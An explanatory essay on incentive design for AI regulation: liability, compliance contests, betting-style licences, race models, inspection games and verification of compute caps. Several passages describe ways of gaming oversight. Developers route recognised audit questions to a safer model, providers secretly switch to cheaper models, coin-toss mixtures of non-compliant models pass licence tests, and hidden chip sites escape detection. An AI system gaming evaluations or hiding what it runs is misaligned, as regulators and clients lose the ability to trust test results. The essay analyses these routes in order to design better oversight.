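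In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes that courts make developers pay for catastrophic risks through punitive damages, which go beyond compensation for the harm a victim has suffered. Suppose a developer runs a 0.1% yearly risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $1 billion a year, and a 10% yearly risk of a lesser accident of the same kind that does $100 million of harm. If a court adds $10 billion in punitive damages whenever the lesser accident happens, the developer's expected punitive damages are $1 billion a year, equal to the expected loss from the catastrophe.

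A developer with $10 billion in assets could not pay that and also compensate the victims. Weil therefore combines punitive damages with strict liability and compulsory insurance, and would require more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities, as the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* explains. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung have argued that tort law cannot deal with very large harms. Weil replies, in a piece published by the Institute for Law & AI, that this is true of current law but that courts and legislators could change it.

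Punitive damages also give developers a new way to game the rules. If a cheap filter stopped the lesser accidents but left the risk of catastrophe unchanged, the developer would save about $1 billion a year in expected damages, while society would gain only $10 million. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts this objection and says that damages should depend heavily on how far preventing the lesser harm would also reduce the greater one. Courts would have to estimate that link for a catastrophe that has never happened. And if no lesser accident preceded the catastrophe, no court would have had a case in which to award the damages.

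## Two formal designs for approving AI models

Liability and insurance make a developer pay for harm or for the risk of it. A regulator could instead keep a model off the market until the developer has shown that it is safe enough. Two mathematical proposals for doing this assume that developers know things the regulator does not. One is a contest that rewards developers for exceeding the legal minimum, where only the developers know what approval and the reward are worth to them. The other is a licence designed so that developers of unsafe models lose money by applying, even though only the developers know how their models behave.

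### A contest above the minimum

Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024), in *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, propose the following procedure:

1. The regulator sets a deadline and a minimum level of compliance, measured as a single score.
2. Each developer decides how much to spend on making its model compliant, and submits it.
3. The regulator bars the models below the minimum and approves the rest.
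4. It pairs the approved models at random. The developer with the higher score in each pair wins a premium, such as a tax credit.

This is an *all-pay auction*, in which every bidder pays its bid whether or not it wins. A developer's bid is the money it spends on compliance, which it cannot get back if its rival does better.

Without the premium, developers would do no more than the minimum. Suppose meeting the minimum costs $20 million. A developer that values approval at $50 million spends exactly $20 million, because it would gain nothing by spending more, and one that values approval at $15 million does not apply.

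Now suppose we add a premium. Each developer values it at somewhere between zero and $10 million, with every amount equally likely, and knows only its own value. In equilibrium, a developer that values the premium at *v* million dollars spends *v*²/20 million dollars above the minimum. The table shows the options for a developer that values the premium at $8 million when its rivals follow this rule.

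| Spending above the minimum | Chance of winning | Average winnings | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| $1.8 million | 60% | $4.8 million | $3.0 million |
| $3.2 million | 80% | $6.4 million | $3.2 million |
| $5.0 million | 100% | $8.0 million | $3.0 million |

In general, if the minimum costs *p* and *f*(*z*) describes how common each premium value *z* is, a developer spends

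$$b(v)=p+\int_0^{v} z\,f(z)\,dz$$

The integral is positive for any developer that values the premium at all, so everyone who applies exceeds the minimum.

In the example, a pair of developers together spends an average of $3.33 million above the minimum. A second-price auction of the premium would raise the same amount on average. The winner values the premium at an average of $6.67 million. If the premium costs the public that much, the public pays $2 for each extra dollar of safety work.

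### Where the 20% comes from

Bornstein and colleagues report that the contest raises compliance by about 20% and participation by up to 15%, compared with a plain minimum standard. They calculated both figures from assumed distributions of how much developers value approval and the premium. In one version the total values were evenly spread, and in the other most were near the middle.

The 20% is an increase in spending, not in measured safety, and it depends on how strict the minimum is. When developers' values are evenly spread, the paper's formula gives a 19% rise in average spending if meeting the minimum costs a quarter of the highest value any developer could place on approval and the premium together. The rise is 12% if the minimum costs half that value, and 10% if it costs three-quarters.

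More developers participate because the contest offers them a prize that the plain standard does not. A flat subsidy for every approved model would also attract more applicants but would give them no reason to exceed the minimum.

The paper also simulates 100,000 pairs of developers and finds that a developer earns less if it spends up to 50% more or less than the amount given by the formula. The simulation checks the mathematics, but it can't show whether real companies would behave this way.

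### Safety as a number that money can buy

The researchers assume that more spending always produces a higher score in the contest. To support this, they trained image classifiers to recognise gender in photographs of faces, and increased the share of training photographs from an under-represented racial group from 5% to 50%. A measure of the difference in error rates between groups fell from 22.6 to 9.4. This is a favourable case, because more balanced data is a well-known remedy for this kind of unfairness. By contrast, a developer that doubles its spending on finding dangerous behaviour in a frontier model may find nothing new.

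The formula also assumes that all developers must spend the same amount to reach a given score. If one developer were known to have much better safety methods, its rivals would have little hope of winning the premium and might do only the minimum.

To reduce safety to one score, someone has to decide how much each part counts. Suppose the score is the average of a mark for refusing to help with weapons and a mark for protecting privacy. A model with 60 for weapons and 95 for privacy scores higher than one with 90 for weapons and 60 for privacy, and developers will work on whichever mark is cheaper to raise. The regulator could set a separate minimum for each mark, but that causes a different problem in the licence scheme.

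The developers' test data and the regulator's must also come from the same source, but this doesn't ensure that either resembles real use. Ordinary customers may ask questions much like those in the test, but someone who wants help with a crime will keep looking for the questions that the model handles worst.

The contest is also open to collusion. If all the developers in the example agreed to do only the minimum, so that the winner was chosen at random, the one that values the premium at $8 million would expect to gain $4 million instead of $3.2 million. Every other developer that values the premium at less than $10 million would also expect to gain more. Bidders in American spectrum auctions have coordinated with far more rivals than a frontier developer has.

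Random pairing can also be unfair, since the second-best model wins nothing if it is paired with the best. The paper suggests dividing the premium by rank instead, so that the developer ranked in the middle gets half.

### How a test can attract bad products

The contest treats the regulator's measurements as exact. A real regulator can test a model on only a limited number of questions, so some bad models pass by luck. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) uses drug approval to show that companies may submit bad products in the hope that they pass by luck.

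Suppose a trial costs $10 million and a useless drug has a 5% chance of passing it. If approval brings a profit of $100 million, a company that knows its drug is useless expects to make $5 million, which does not cover the trial. If approval brings $1 billion, the company expects $50 million and has an incentive to apply. If companies test twenty useless drugs for every effective one, and an effective drug has an 80% chance of passing, 56% of approved drugs will be useless. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) concludes that the usual kind of statistical test is not incentive compatible.

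An approval rule deters bad products only if the chance that one passes is no higher than the cost of applying divided by the profit from approval. Bates and colleagues estimate that the usual American requirement of two successful trials deters a company with a useless drug that would earn $10 billion, but not quite one whose useless drug would earn $100 billion. If one success in two trials were enough, as has happened in extreme cases, the company with the $10 billion drug could expect a profit of $444 million.

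The same arithmetic applies to AI. If an application costs $50 million and approval is worth $10 billion, the test must pass no more than one bad model in 200. A regulator can make the test stricter or raise the fee, but then good models fail more often or cost more to submit, and their developers may stop applying.

### Licences that depend on the results

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) builds on an idea from Bates and colleagues. The regulator offers a menu of licences instead of just approving or rejecting a model. A developer pays a fee, chooses a licence and submits its model for testing. The licence sets in advance how much the developer may earn after each possible set of results, up to a maximum.

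The menu has to satisfy two conditions:

- *Obedience*: a developer whose model breaks the rules expects to earn no more than the fee, whichever licence it chooses.
- *Feasibility*: a developer whose model follows the rules expects to earn more than the fee from at least one licence.

If both hold, non-compliant developers stay out and compliant ones apply, although the regulator has seen nothing but test results.

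Such a licence can work like a bet. Suppose a model must get fewer than 10% of questions wrong, and the fee is $1 million. The licence starts with an earnings cap of $1 million. Each correct answer raises the cap by 10%, and each error cuts it by 90%.

| Model's error rate | Average change in the cap per question | Average cap after 20 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +5% | $2.65 million |
| 10% | 0 | $1.00 million |
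| 15% | −5% | $0.36 million |

The developer in effect bets the fee on its own model. The regulator doesn't need to know the error rate, because the bet is unprofitable for any developer whose model gets 10% or more of the questions wrong. A developer whose model is only slightly better than that can choose smaller stakes, such as a rise of 5% and a cut of 45%. Singh and colleagues prove that if the rule limits an average and the test is long enough, every compliant developer can find a profitable licence of this kind.

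*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) lets the applicant stop testing whenever it likes. In an ordinary test, the applicant could exploit this by stopping as soon as the results happened to look good. The bet prevents this because the expected gain on every question is zero or less for a bad model, so the applicant can't expect to profit from one, whatever stopping rule it uses.

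They also show how a regulator could widen a licence in stages. Suppose a score that measures the evidence for a model starts at 1. A bad model has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, and at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100. The regulator could charge a fee of $1 million, then let the developer earn $10 million when the score reaches 20 and another $50 million when it reaches 100. A bad model would bring in at most $0.5 million on average from each stage, so the two stages together would at most cover the fee.

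### When such licences can exist

Each model has a *result distribution*, which gives the probability of each test result. Singh and colleagues' main theorem states that a menu can be both obedient and feasible if and only if the set of non-compliant result distributions is closed and convex.

*Closed* means that the set includes its boundary. If a model that erred on exactly 10% of questions counted as compliant, some licence would have to be profitable for it, and that licence would also be profitable for a model that erred very slightly more often.

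*Convex* means that any random mixture of non-compliant models is also non-compliant. A rule can easily fail this condition. Suppose a model must err on fewer than 10% of questions from each of two groups of users, and a developer has two models that each break the rule for a different group. If the developer tosses a coin to decide which model answers each question, the average error rate can fall below 10% for both groups, and the mixture then complies.

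| | Errors, group 1 | Errors, group 2 | Follows the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 15% | No |
| Model B | 15% | 2% | No |
| Coin toss between A and B | 8.5% | 8.5% | Yes |

No menu treats all three correctly. Under any licence, the coin toss earns on average halfway between what A and B would earn. If neither A nor B would recover the fee on average, the coin toss wouldn't either, so a compliant developer stays out. Any licence that makes the coin toss profitable also makes at least one of A and B profitable.

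The other half of the theorem relies on a known result in geometry, that a flat surface can always separate a closed convex set from a point outside it. Singh and colleagues turn that surface into a licence that is profitable for the compliant model but for none of the non-compliant ones.

Checklists cause a problem even when no single item does, because a model fails a checklist if it fails any item. The models that exceed a limit on average errors for group 1, for example, form a convex set, because mixing two of them gives a third that also exceeds it. But the models that fail at least one of several items rarely form a convex set, because mixing two models with different faults can dilute both faults enough for the mixture to pass. Rules about the worst-treated group of users have the same problem.

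### What a regulator can do about it

A regulator can keep out every non-compliant model by treating all mixtures of non-compliant models as non-compliant too, but this also excludes many compliant ones. A model with error rates of 10% and 0% breaks the two-group rule, and so does one with 0% and 10%, so the regulator must also exclude their even mixture, at 5% and 5%. The two error rates must now add up to less than 10%. This rules out half of the combinations of error rates that the original rule allowed, including that of a model that errs on 6% of questions from each group.

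The regulator could also replace the rule with a limit on average errors, which it can enforce with licences. If the average must be below 10%, model A is approved with 8.5%, although it errs on 15% of questions from group 2. To exclude every model that breaks the original rule, the regulator would have to lower the limit to 5%, which would bar the same good models as before.

Longer tests partly solve this problem. The theorem treats the whole test as one random draw, as if a single coin toss decided which model took it. If the developer tosses a coin for every question, a long test can distinguish the mixture from both A and B. Suppose the regulator asks 1,000 questions from each group, and allows earnings of 20 times the fee if the model makes at most 84 errors in each group. A model that errs on 10% of questions from one group passes less than 5% of the time, so its developer can't expect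 to recover the fee. The mixture passes about 23% of the time, so its developer can expect to earn more than four times the fee. Developers of compliant models with error rates just below both limits could still expect to lose money on this licence.

Whether the coin toss is a trick depends on the rule's purpose. If the rule is meant to give each group accurate answers, the mixture serves the worse-treated group better than either model alone. But if the errors help people build weapons, a user can repeat a request until the weaker model answers it.

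### Three experiments with licences

Singh and colleagues tested their scheme on small, artificial problems. In the first experiment, a regulator banned three result distributions, and a developer offered an even mixture of them. The developer got a profitable licence when the regulator checked the mixture against each banned distribution separately, but not when the regulator also banned mixtures.

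The second experiment used photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds. In the training data, 95% of the waterbirds appeared against water, so a model could do well by looking at the background instead of the bird. The regulator wanted to license only models that did not rely on this shortcut. The fee was 15, and the most a model could earn was 250. A model trained to do well on the hard cases, such as waterbirds on land, earned the maximum, while a conventionally trained model never earned back the fee. But the regulator had an unusual advantage, because it defined non-compliance using a copy of the conventional model.

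In the third experiment, a model's rates of positive decisions for two groups had to differ by less than 0.6. The licence was based on how often two people, one from each group, received different decisions, which is easier to measure but exaggerates the difference between the groups. It kept out the non-compliant developers, but also some compliant ones whose true difference was 0.5.

All the developers in these experiments were simulated, and they behaved as the theory requires. A real developer might be overconfident and apply without knowing that its model is non-compliant. Risk aversion is less of a problem, since Bates and colleagues show that risk-averse developers with bad products still don't apply, though some with good products may not apply either. The scheme also assumes that developers want only the earnings the licence controls. A limit on sales gives a developer no reason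 to make a model safer if it plans to use the model only for its own research.

### Models that change after the test

Both designs approve a model based on one test, but developers can change a model after it passes. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had language models decide how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. Facchini tested four models in September 2025 and tried to repeat the test a year later. By then, their providers had retired two and withdrawn a third from the service used for the study. The fourth still had the same name, but its preference for founders from elite universities was about four-fifths as strong as before.

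The direction of the bias was more stable than its size. Every model in the comparison favoured elite universities, including the replacements for the retired ones. A regulator might therefore learn something lasting about a class of models from one test, but not whether a particular model is still below a numerical limit. New York City nevertheless accepts an audit of a hiring tool for up to a year. Providers promised zero to six months' notice of changes and missed the promised date in both cases that Facchini could check. Facchini proposes repeating the audit whenever the model changes and labelling every response with the version that produced it.

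A provider can also switch models without announcing it. In *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026) give an example in which Claude Opus 4.1 completed 61% of tasks and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 50%, but Opus cost more than three times as much to run. Suppose a client pays for each completed task and leaves after the first success. A provider that secretly used the older model would need two attempts on average instead of 1.6, but would still spend less overall.

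Paying only for an unbroken run of successes does not work if the client leaves after the first failure, because the provider then gets nothing whichever model it used. Velasevic and colleagues tie payment to a running statistical test of which model is answering, so the provider does best to use the promised model no matter when the client leaves. A regulator could keep adjusting a licence in the same way after the model is on sale.

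*Ventor-QTest* (2026) points out that outside testers can use a model's answers to show that the service differs from the one advertised, but not which part has changed or whether anyone changed it on purpose. That makes it hard to justify a penalty for deception.

A developer that recognises the regulator's questions could also send them to a safer model, much as a factory can run its filters only on audit day. The regulator can make this harder by testing at random times through ordinary customer accounts, the equivalent of Gujarat's backchecks. Verifiers with access to a developer's staff and records could check directly which model answered.

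Testing a practical number of answers cannot rule out very rare failures. Suppose a rule requires that a model cause serious harm in fewer than one answer in a million. Under a betting licence for this rule, each harmless answer can raise the earnings cap by only about a millionth, because a larger rise would make the bet profitable for models that break the rule. The developer would need about three million harmless answers in a row to raise its cap to 20 times the fee.

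## Agreements between rival developers and states

A regulator can refuse a licence to a developer in its own country, but nobody can refuse one to China or the United States, and no company can fine a rival for breaking a promise. An agreement between such parties has to be *self-enforcing*, which means each party must do better by joining than by staying out, and better by complying than by cheating secretly. The members also have to carry out any punishment themselves.

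### The race without an agreement

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* is the teams' *enmity*. When *e* is 1, a team values a rival's success no more than a disaster.

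Suppose enmity is 1, everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is 0.3 ahead. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could win by choosing a level just below 0.2, and it would, because an almost 20% chance of success is better than the zero it gets from losing. The highest safety level at which the leader is secure is 0.3, which means a 70% risk of disaster. In general, this level equals the leader's lead divided by the enmity, so at an enmity of 0.5 the leader could choose 0.6.

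A team that knows nobody's capability, not even its own, reasons differently. If it cuts safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the cut only adds risk. The gain and the loss balance at

$$s=\frac{\mu}{en}$$

or at full safety if this is above 1. The paper's formulas give the following risks of disaster:

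| Teams | Enmity | µ | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The race becomes more dangerous with more rivals, greater enmity or a lower µ, which means that cutting corners matters more relative to skill. Knowledge of teams' capabilities also increases the danger. A team that learns it is weak takes more risks, and a leader that learns a rival is close behind has to cut corners to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues find that the race is always safest when teams know neither their own capability nor anyone else's. Knowing everyone's capability can be more or less dangerous than knowing only one's own, depending on the circumstances, as the last row shows.

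Adding rivals can even lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With an enmity of 0.5 and µ at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%. Only weak teams gamble in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

Rivals who inspect each other's laboratories under a treaty may learn who is ahead. If the treaty then collapses, the result about knowledge suggests that the race could be more dangerous than it was before the treaty. Inspectors can reduce this danger by reporting only whether a developer followed the rules.

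Later work changes some of the assumptions. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the race lasts many rounds, and unsafe teams move faster and save the cost of precautions. If something goes wrong, only the team that cut corners suffers, and a team that cuts corners half the time runs half the risk of one that always does. Bova's model of auditors has a similar structure. This structure fits a failure that ruins one company more closely than it fits a disaster that harms everyone.

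*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) takes Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race in which everyone's capability is known and adds a promise by the companies to share any enormous profits. Sharing should have much the same effect as lower enmity, because it narrows the gap between winning and losing.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested whether human players choosing between safe and unsafe development would respond mainly to the level of risk, their own taste for risk or their position in the race. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, so players could not be sure how long they had to catch up. Falling behind drove players to unsafe choices. This fits the warning about knowledge, since players can react to being behind only if they know it, although people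 running a real company may behave differently.

### When honest members join

Suppose joining an AI agreement and following its rules is worth a net 3 to a state. A member that secretly breaks the rules gains another 10, but a member loses 20 if inspectors report it for a breach. Inspectors wrongly report an honest member 10% of the time. An honest member then expects 3 − 0.1 × 20, or 1, so it joins. A member that cheats expects 3 + 10 − 20*p*, where *p* is the chance that inspectors catch it. Honesty is the better choice only if *p* is at least 60%.

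A harsher penalty deters cheating at a lower detection rate, but honest members also pay it whenever the inspectors are wrong.

| Penalty | Honest member's expected gain | Detection rate needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 60% |
| 25 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 30 | 0 | 43% |
| 40 | −1 | 35% |

If the penalty is above 30, honest states stay out. With a penalty of 40 and a detection rate of 30%, an honest member would expect to lose 1 and a cheater would expect to gain 1, so only states that planned to cheat would sign. More accurate inspectors would help with both problems. If they wrongly accused honest members only 5% of the time, honest states would accept any penalty below 60, and at penalties near that limit a detection rate of about 22% would be enough to deter cheating.

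The members also need a way to impose the penalty. A court can seize a company's assets, but a state can withdraw from a treaty. If the others respond only by ending its membership, and membership is worth 3 a year, the state's losses take almost seven years to reach 20.

### How often to inspect

Arms control gave rise to a branch of game theory about inspections. In the early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union were arguing over how many inspections a ban on nuclear tests should allow. Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, worked out how an inspector should spread a limited number of visits over time. The visits have to be unpredictable, because otherwise the other side can time its cheating to fall between them.

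Suppose there are no false alarms and a visit always uncovers any breach. A state still gains 10 by cheating and loses 20 if inspectors catch it, so it has no reason to cheat if they visit at least half the time. But inspectors would rather not visit a state that is complying. If a visit costs them 1 and catching a breach is worth 5 to them, they visit only when they think a breach is at least 20% likely. In the Nash equilibrium, they visit half the time and the state cheats 20% of the time.

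Doubling the penalty to 40 does not reduce cheating in this game. Inspectors respond by visiting only a quarter of the time, and the state still cheats 20% of the time. Halving the cost of a visit would reduce cheating to 10%.

Michael Maschler showed in 1966 that inspectors do better if they can commit to how often they will visit. The state complies if it believes their promise to visit slightly more than half the time. A treaty could therefore require a permanent inspectorate to make a fixed number of visits each year, so that members don't have to decide each time whether a visit is worth the expense and the diplomatic row.

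### Treaties that attract members

Inspections don't give a state a reason to join an agreement. Climate treaties have the same difficulty, because a country benefits when others cut emissions even if it doesn't join. In a 1994 paper on self-enforcing environmental agreements, Scott Barrett looked for stable groups of countries, which no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose there are ten states, and each one that slows its AI development loses 1 unit of benefit but gives every state, including itself, 0.4 units. No state slows down alone. If all ten slow down, each gains 10 × 0.4 − 1, or 3. But a state that leaves the agreement gains 9 × 0.4, or 3.6, if the other nine continue. States keep leaving until three remain, each gaining 0.2. None of the three leaves, because the other two would then lose by continuing and would stop.

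Barrett found that a treaty may attract many members only when it achieves little. If each of ten states gives up 1 by showing restraint, and its restraint is worth 0.11 to every state, including itself, then restraint is worthwhile only when all ten take part, because nine would each get back only 0.99. All ten stay in the treaty, but each gains only 0.1.

In 2015 William Nordhaus proposed a remedy called a *climate club*, whose members put a tariff on imports from countries outside it. A state that joins the AI agreement gives up 1 and gains 0.4 from its own restraint, a net loss of 0.6. Any penalty on outsiders above 0.6 therefore makes joining the better choice, however many states have already joined. Tariffs suit this purpose because they raise revenue for the members that impose them, whereas many other sanctions hurt both sides.

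An AI club could withhold chips instead, but this would put less pressure on a state that can make its own. The penalty for staying out would also have to be higher than in the climate case if outsiders could use the members' restraint to overtake them.

### What a treaty on AI could verify

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) surveys eight detailed proposals for verifying and enforcing international AI agreements. Only four cap the compute that a developer may use to train a model. Aaron Scher and colleagues propose the strictest cap. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) allows ten times as much compute, and the proposals by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and by Anthony Aguirre each allow a thousand times as much.

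How hard cheating would be depends greatly on the cap. The last column below assumes a hidden site with 10,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips running at 40% of their top speed.

| Proposal | Largest training run allowed (operations) | Time the hidden site needs to reach the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 3 days |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | 1 month |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 8 years |

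The two stricter caps would ban some training runs that are too small to produce a frontier model under the FRONTIER Act, which sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Miotti and Aguirre also limit how fast a group of chips may run. At Aguirre's limit of 10²⁰ operations a second, the largest permitted training run would take almost four months. Miotti's limit is a tenth of Aguirre's, so the same run would take about three years.

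Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks. Inspectors must make sure that the chips they monitor are used within the rules, that newly made chips go to monitored sites, and that nobody has hidden any existing chips. The first task looks feasible. Inspectors could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and check a declared training run by rerunning part of it. If they were still unsure, they could cut off the power.

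New chips are also fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. Only ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC makes almost all of those chips, and three firms make the memory they need. In the worst case, members could halt production.

Hidden chips are the hardest problem. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large water-cooled equipment, which is unusual on a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. Joshua Clymer built a classifier to recognise data centres in satellite images. In its test, it found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four below. Sales records and company documents help but don't account for every chip. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner, and Koopmanschap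 and Barten estimate that about a million would remain unaccounted for after further work.

According to a single analysis, inspectors could find most sites with at least about 10,000 H100s if nobody tried to conceal them. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better. With deliberate concealment, nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

A loose cap is therefore easier to enforce, because breaking it within a reasonable time requires a site that satellites can probably find. As algorithms improve, the cap has to be lowered to keep excluding the same abilities, which reduces the detection rate. Al Ramiah and colleagues want an expert panel to revise the cap regularly, using tests of what models can do with less compute. A lower cap could also cause more false alarms, because an estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres are above 0.1 megawatts, compared with 335 to 1,325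 above 10 megawatts.

Al Ramiah and colleagues also propose building limits into chips, which would stop working without a valid licence. Like Hurwicz's car park exit that slashes tyres, such a chip would enforce the rule without anyone deciding on a punishment. But the technology is not ready, and it would not limit chips that people already own.

Koopmanschap and Barten do not explain how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement or how members would respond to a breach, though a self-enforcing treaty needs answers to both.

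### Promises that depend on other people's promises

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares AI companies to players in the *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, but both would be better off if they both cooperated. Some OpenAI researchers had signed a petition for a coordinated slowdown. A *conditional commitment* can help because it binds each party only if enough others take part, so nobody has to slow down alone.

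Suppose the agreement among ten states takes effect only if all ten join. A state that refuses then gets 0 instead of 3.6, because the other nine don't go ahead. It would get 3 by joining. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, had a similar condition. It took effect only after at least eleven countries, with two-thirds of the world's consumption of the restricted chemicals, had ratified it. It also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, as a club would.

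The condition works only if states believe it. If one state refuses, the other nine would each gain 2.6 by going ahead anyway, so that state may hold out, hoping they will drop the condition.

OpenAI has made conditional promises on its own. In its 2018 charter, it promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first. Its April 2025 safety framework allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Neither document bound any other company, and OpenAI itself judged whether the conditions had been met.

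The commitments AI companies made in autumn 2026 were closer to one company matching another. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes three steps: giving outside evaluators access like that of employees, limits on the pace of AI agreed among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, committed the company to the first step whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman then said that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

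Conditional promises between companies require someone to confirm that the others have slowed down, and embedded evaluators could do this. But agreed limits on pace may need government support, as Amodei notes, because some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult. Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back, as bidders did in the spectrum auctions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks Congress to legislate speed limits on AI that improves itself, but rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable. A law would spare American companies the dilemma by binding all of them, but it would not bind companies in China.

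The voluntary accord that AI companies signed with President Trump in September has no such force. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that the heads of Microsoft and other companies attended the meeting without signing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also names no common auditor or testing method. A company that broke its promise would risk its reputation and perhaps prompt legislation.

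### Diplomacy at the end of 2026

The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and to begin a regular dialogue. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries also planned to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to UA.News' *Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this.

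The incident channel may well last, because it requires little of either side and each can stop sending warnings if the other does. In Barrett's model, the treaties that everyone is willing to join also require little. Neither government has promised to slow down. After the September summit, Trump said that the United States was not "going to be putting on brakes" and was at least a year ahead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a long lead allows the leader to be careful. A government that believed it was a year ahead could spend some of that year on safety without losing the race.

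AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests starting with American regulation and extending it abroad later. It argues that slowing American companies would slow China too, partly because the American models available to Chinese companies would be less capable. If so, the United States would lose less of its lead by regulating first than it would in a simple race model.

Britain wants a broader agreement. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a *Manchester Compact* on AI for the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, which Britain will chair in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four "guardrails", and so far they contain more principles than incentives:

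| Guardrail | What it could contribute to a self-enforcing agreement |
|---|---|
| People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in | A standard to comply with, once someone can test for it |
| Developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly | Evidence of breaches, if silence costs a developer more than reporting |
| Independent experts check how developers manage risks | A chance of detection, if the experts have access and don't depend on the developers |
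| AI benefits the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors | An aim, with no duty that inspectors could check |

The first guardrail is the hardest to turn into a rule. Britain's AI Security Institute wrote that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The second and third could work much like the audits in the FRONTIER Act, but only if national governments enforce them. The proposal doesn't yet penalize countries that fail to enforce them or require a certain number of countries to join.

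There is time to add these. The institute plans to publish draft standards before the G20 meets in Miami this month, and leaders would sign the compact in Manchester on 27–28 November 2027. The G20's record suggests they may not sign. *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025) notes that the G20's 2019 AI principles were non-binding. The G20 also works by consensus, and *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails.

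Britain can offer members the expertise of its AI Security Institute, which Burnham said he was opening up to other countries to help them make frontier models safe. If Britain reserved some of that help for countries that signed the compact and accepted checks, joining would be better than staying out, at least for countries without such an institute. The United States and China would need a larger benefit, and Britain does not control the supply of chips.
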